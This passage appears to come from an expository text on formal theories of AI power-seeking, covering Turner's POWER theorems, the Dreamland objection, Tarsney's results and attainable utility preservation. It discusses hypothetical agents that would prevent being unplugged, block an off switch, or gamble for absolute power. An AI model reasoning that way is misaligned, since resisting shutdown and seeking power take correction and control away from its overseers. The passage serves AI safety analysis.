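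To test the counting argument, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the other options, so the theorem implies that most shuffled reward functions favour entering it. Either telling agents about Dreamland would easily remove the danger, or agents would recognise that its states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will pursue.

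A planner can escape this dilemma by giving all the sheep the same value, as in the version of the fork where three outcomes share one value, but an empowerment maximiser can't. If Dreamland lets the agent choose among 1,024 distinguishable states, it offers 10 bits of empowerment at every step, and the agent will go in unless the ordinary world offers more. The objection therefore applies more strongly to agents rewarded for options. Such agents are easy to distract and, in principle, easy to contain. In practice, Dreamland would run on a computer that could be unplugged, and an agent that could still act outside Dreamland would have a reason to prevent that.

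The theorem compares a reward function with its rearrangements, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers produces a rearrangement, but doesn't show that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

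This is a good objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by noting that designers try to specify good rewards and that some rearrangements are more likely than others. The disagreement is about how reliably training produces the intended goals, which neither side's mathematics covers.

The objection doesn't apply to a reward for options, because no one has to shuffle rewards to arrive at it, but a related doubt remains. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue that reward in new situations. An agent trained on empowerment might learn to seek open spaces or full inventories, and keep seeking them where they no longer give it control.

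### Options that no measure can rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses fewer assumptions to examine what is true in the idea. His agents choose among *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. He assumes very little about their goals: no outcome is favoured in advance, any pattern of values is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

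If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Real choices seldom fit either description, because most rule out some options. Tarsney therefore also compares situations after swapping outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, and this is the only way to compare the branches at the fork. For these comparisons, his general guarantees are weaker, and in some cases the agent is no more likely to choose the situation with more lotteries than the other.

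He then proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses a choice between two abilities, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that would accept any of nine outcomes prefers to rule out the tenth, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely.

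Empowerment and POWER both assign numbers to these abilities. Calculating them for the ten-outcome case, with independent uniform values for POWER, shows that they disagree:

| Ability | Value if nine outcomes are good | Value if one outcome is good | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.545 | 0.152 bits |
| Favour one outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.568 | 0.133 bits |

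An empowerment maximiser will always choose the ability to rule out an outcome, and a designer who knows the formula can predict this. For many goals, though, the other ability is more useful, so Tarsney's result implies that a more empowered agent isn't always better placed to get what it wants.

Tarsney allows one exception. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other situation for every goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If future AI systems have a real chance of getting it, the gaps in the ranking matter much less. But if they have many rivals and can gain power only at great risk, the theorems predict little about them.

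Agents rewarded for options may take more risk to gain power than agents with ordinary goals, because no outcome already satisfies them. Suppose a planner with an ordinary goal is sure of an outcome worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gamble with a 10% chance of absolute power, and nothing otherwise, is worth at most 0.1 to it, so it declines. Now suppose an agent that maximises expected empowerment has 1 bit and is offered a 10% chance of being able to choose among a million outcomes, which is about 20 bits. The gamble is worth 2 bits on average, so the agent accepts it despite a 90% risk of losing all control.

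Someone can have absolute power over an outcome without having power over unwilling people. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different things and stop deferring to each other.

### The same measure as a restraint

An agent's ability to achieve many goals can also serve as a warning signal. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed this in 2020 under the name *attainable utility preservation*. The agent has an ordinary task, and a penalty applies when an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

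adjusted reward = task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could achieve for the i-th additional goal after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The additional goals serve to measure what the agent can do, so they needn't be anything the designer wants.

Suppose an agent can reach one end state if it does nothing, and opening a door would add two more. If the additional goals assign each end state an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, opening the door raises the best value the agent can attain from 1/2 to 3/4 on average. At λ = 1 the penalty is 0.25, so the agent opens the door only if that improves its task reward by more than 0.25. An empowerment maximiser would gain 1.58 bits by opening the door.

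The formula takes absolute values, so losses count as well as gains. An agent that gave up two of three options would also incur a penalty of 0.25. Simply reversing the sign of empowerment would instead reward an agent for disabling itself. Comparing each action with doing nothing also discourages interference with an off switch. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it able to achieve very little, so blocking the switch would change its abilities greatly and incur a large penalty.

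The penalty doesn't reduce the need for lookahead, because the agent has to learn a value function for every additional goal as well as for its task. It also measures only the agent's own abilities, so the agent can break a neighbour's vase without penalty if none of the additional goals involves it. The strength of the penalty, λ, is also difficult to choose. With λ at 0.1, the agent would open the door for any gain above 0.025, and with λ at 10 it would leave the door shut even for a task reward of 2.
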